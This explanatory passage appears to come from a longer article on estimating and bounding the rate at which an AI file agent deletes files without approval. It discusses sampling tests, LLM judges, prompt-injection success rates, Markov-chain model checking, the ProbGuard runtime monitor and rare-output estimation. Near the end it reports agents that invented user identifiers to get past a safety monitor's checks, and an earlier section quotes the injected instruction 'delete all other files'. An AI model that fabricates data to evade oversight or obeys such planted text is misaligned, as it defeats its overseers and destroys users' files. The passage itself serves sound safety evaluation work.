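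Under the zero-failure rule, about 300,000 sessions without a violation, or 15% of one day's use, support the limit at 95% confidence. An agent exactly at the limit would have three violations in such a sample on average, and an agent with a tenth of that violation rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

The rule assumes independent samples. If the company picks sessions at random from one day's records, the picks are close enough to independent even if the violations are not. The test would still be valid for that day if all 20 violations came from one customer with an odd folder structure. Extending the result to next month also requires assuming that next month's sessions will be similar, which could be false if, for example, a faulty update to one popular tool causes thousands of violations in an afternoon.

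Simulated sessions are more of a problem. Suppose the company writes 3,000 tasks and runs each 100 times. If the agent either always or never violates the requirement on a given task, the 300,000 runs provide only as much evidence as running each task once, which supports a limit of 10⁻³.

### When labelling errors exceed the limit

People cannot read 300,000 transcripts, so the company would probably use another language model to judge which sessions contain a violation. Suppose this judge wrongly flags one safe session in a thousand, a rate 100 times the limit. It will flag about 300 sessions in the sample even if the agent never commits a violation. An agent exactly at the limit would add about three, far less than the random variation of about 17 in the number of false flags.

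Subtracting the false flags hardly helps. Even if the company knew the judge's false-flag rate exactly, it would need about 27 million sessions to shrink the margin of error to 10⁻⁵. In practice, it would also have to estimate that rate.

Having people review the 300 flagged sessions is much easier. This removes the false flags but doesn't find the violations that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of all violations at random, the company needs 600,000 sessions instead of 300,000. To measure the miss rate, the company can insert unapproved deletions into copies of real transcripts. If the judge finds all of 299 such insertions, the company can be 95% confident that the judge finds at least 99% of violations of that kind. Real violations may be less obvious, for instance when the user approved deleting a file with a similar name.

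A better solution is to rely less on the judge and have the storage system record every deletion and overwrite. Suppose these records show that 2% of sessions contain one. An overall limit of 10⁻⁵ then allows a violation in at most one of every 2,000 such sessions, and finding no violations in about 6,000 of them is enough to support that limit. People can review 6,000 sessions, though they must make fewer than one error in 2,000. The method also depends on the storage system recording every way of destroying data.

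A designer could avoid labelling errors by defining the failure as whatever the labeller flags. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that one could formalise "the model writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs". The event is then exact, but a bound on its probability only limits how often GPT-4 answers yes, whereas customers care about what happens to their files.

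### Using a published rate instead

The model developer's figures can't replace the company's own test if they measure a different quantity. In OpenAI's test, for instance, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the malicious instructions hidden in third-party material. The other 0.21% is the share of these attacks that succeeded, which differs from the probability that a session contains a harmful action because most sessions contain no attack.

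The company can still use the figure as one input to its calculation. A document the agent reads might contain the sentence "delete all other files". If one session in 210 contained such an attack and 0.21% of the attacks succeeded, attacks alone would use up the limit of 10⁻⁵. The company would have to find out how common such documents are among its customers and whether they resemble the attacks in the test.

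The company would also need to know the number of attacks. At 95% confidence, two successes in 950 attempts would give an upper limit of about 0.66% on the success rate, and 210 in 100,000 would give about 0.24%. The figure doesn't cover unapproved deletions that the agent makes without an attack, because it misunderstood its user.

### Turning a language model into a Markov chain

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the process is a Markov chain whose states are texts. Model checking might therefore seem to make sampling unnecessary.

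The probability of any particular continuation is then the product of its token probabilities. If the agent begins a delete command with probability 0.001 and completes it with a certain file name with probability 0.02, that command has probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. A program can calculate this even if the agent never issues the command. But many other commands destroy data, and this calculation covers only one context. A chain for the whole session would also need probabilities for the user's replies and the results of the agent's tools.

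*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a program that builds such chains for short texts. At each step, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, or it has kept a maximum number, such as 15. It sends the remaining probability to a single final state, where the text ends. A separate function turns each text into a number, for example by counting male and female words, and the model checker Storm evaluates a PCTL formula about that number.

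In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens. The probability of text leaning towards male words was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female words. The chain used to compute the first probability had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

The weak point is the probability the program discards. If it keeps only 80% at each step, up to 67% of the total (1 − 0.8⁵) can end up in the final state within five tokens, or more if the limit on tokens per step cuts the selection short. Gross and colleagues describe their results as exact for the reduced chain, but for the actual model 0.0365 is a lower bound, and the true probability could be as high as 0.71. The difference may be small in practice. When they continued the same sentence for two tokens with Gemma-2B, raising the limit from 9 tokens to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to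 9,637 but the probability only from 0.004 to 0.005.

For the deletion requirement, a lower bound on the failure probability can show that the agent violates the limit but not that it meets it. To show that the agent meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ over only five tokens, the program could discard at most about two millionths of the probability at each step. Rare outputs usually begin with improbable tokens, which this method discards first.

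### A chain over abstract states

An engineer can merge many situations into a few states instead of discarding improbable texts. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to monitor an agent while it runs. An expert chooses some yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and uses the proportions as probabilities. As the agent runs, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

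For the file agent, the conditions could be "a deletion is planned", "the user has approved it" and "the file is gone". The monitor could then step in when the agent plans a deletion and tends to go ahead from that state without asking.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that uses GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
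| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warnings prevented about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes, with moderate drawbacks. The monitor required a 90% chance of staying safe, but 14.07% of tasks were still unsafe. This can happen because the threshold determines when the monitor intervenes and doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate.

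They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one only 0.01 seconds ahead. Raising θ gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

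The main weakness is that each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. By the paper's own analysis, estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving tests. A stronger guarantee in the household tests takes between 530 and 100,000 runs. An error of 0.1 is also 10,000 times the limit for the file agent.

The household chains avoid probabilities of zero by adding one imaginary transition to each possible next state. Suppose 30 recorded sessions each pass once through "deletion planned, not approved", which has three possible next states, and none ends in an unapproved deletion. The program would still estimate the probability of an unapproved deletion from that state as 1/33, or 3%. This estimate is above zero only because of the imaginary transition, and it would take about 100,000 visits to the state without an unapproved deletion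 to bring it down to 10⁻⁵.

The chain also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If "approved" does not record which file the user approved, the chain puts a careful agent and a careless one in the same state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the early warnings as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. They expect further studies to find substantially different figures. ProbGuard is the only one of their 38 studies that uses probabilistic models, and they list probabilistic specification as an open problem. (They also mention AgentGuard, from outside the 38, which learns an MDP while the agent is running.)

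Their review describes a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the checks. This evidence is also rated "Very Low". Still, the company should not let its agent write the record of approvals.

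### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An abstract chain built from a few dozen runs is too coarse to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵, and random sampling is slow. Wu and Hilton looked for faster methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight distributions of random input text and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and model. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

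Two of their methods use importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the token and then reweights the results, as testers do for other rare failures. This works only if a search finds at least one input that produces the token.

Another method can estimate the token's probability even if no sample produces it. It records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. Suppose the rare token appears only if each part has an unusual value that occurs in one of 10,000 samples. Among 65,536 samples, six or seven will have the unusual first part and about as many the unusual second part, but probably none will have both. The method then combines every first part with every second part. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the token, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. This is right if the parts are independent, but if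 the two unusual values always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates overall. But it often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A company testing a real agent would not know those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, score the estimates without this adjustment. They also propose a new method that applies splitting to the model's internal activity, moving in stages from typical activity towards activity that produces the rare token. On the same test, its estimates were usually closer to the truth than those from recombining parts, which tend to be too high.

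The ranking reverses if the score punishes underestimates heavily. With p the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton use the score

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. The recombining method scores better than splitting because its errors are mostly overestimates, which are the safer kind. This is the relevant comparison for a limit on deletions. But neither method provides a confidence level, so neither can replace the 300,000 sessions.

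All these results concern single tokens in small models with random input. Parulekar and Liu describe work that is closer to the file agent. Angell et al. (2026) take a fixed request and alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then reweight the complete answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would produce harmful ones. Dorman et al. (2026) also study complete answers, using random walks through possible texts.

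A company may also want to know how its agent will handle the worst request it receives. Jones and co-authors (2025) estimate, for each test request, the probability that the model misbehaves if asked repeatedly. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how high this probability will be for the worst request in a much larger set. Suppose the worst of 100 requests leads to an unapproved deletion with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every hundredfold increase, the worst of a million requests leads to one with probability 10⁻².

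This forecast is not a failure probability per session. A request that makes up one session in a million and fails 1% of the time adds only 10⁻⁸ to the average. But if a popular tutorial recommended that request and its share rose to one session in a thousand, it would use up the entire limit. The forecast also assumes that the trend in the test continues, and nobody can check this before release for requests unlike those tested.

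### Limiting tail risk in training and use

Designers can also try to reduce the tail directly. In 2024 Sapana Chaudhary and co-authors fine-tuned language models to improve CVaR, which concentrated training on the worst outputs. They tested the method on toxic language. It suits harms that occur fairly often. With a tail of 1%, 10,000 training sessions of the file agent give 100 tail sessions. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the 10,000 sessions would contain 0.1 unapproved deletions on average, so training would mostly improve other behavior. The company would need to construct situations in which the agent is more likely to delete files too early.

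Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and adjust a filter around it. Catherine Chen and co-authors proposed one in 2025 that compares an automatic harm score with human ratings and sets the filter so that a tail measure such as CVaR stays below a limit with high confidence. The file agent could similarly score each planned action and ask the user to confirm any that scores above a cut-off. But for a limit of 10⁻⁵, even the basic conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets, requires at least 99,999 labelled examples.

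A simpler safeguard for this requirement is to have the storage system refuse to delete or overwrite a file unless the user has confirmed the action in a separate window that the agent cannot operate. Engineers can then check a small program instead of a language model. The remaining danger is that users who see the window twenty times a day will stop reading it, and the company's definition would count the deletions they confirm without reading as approved.
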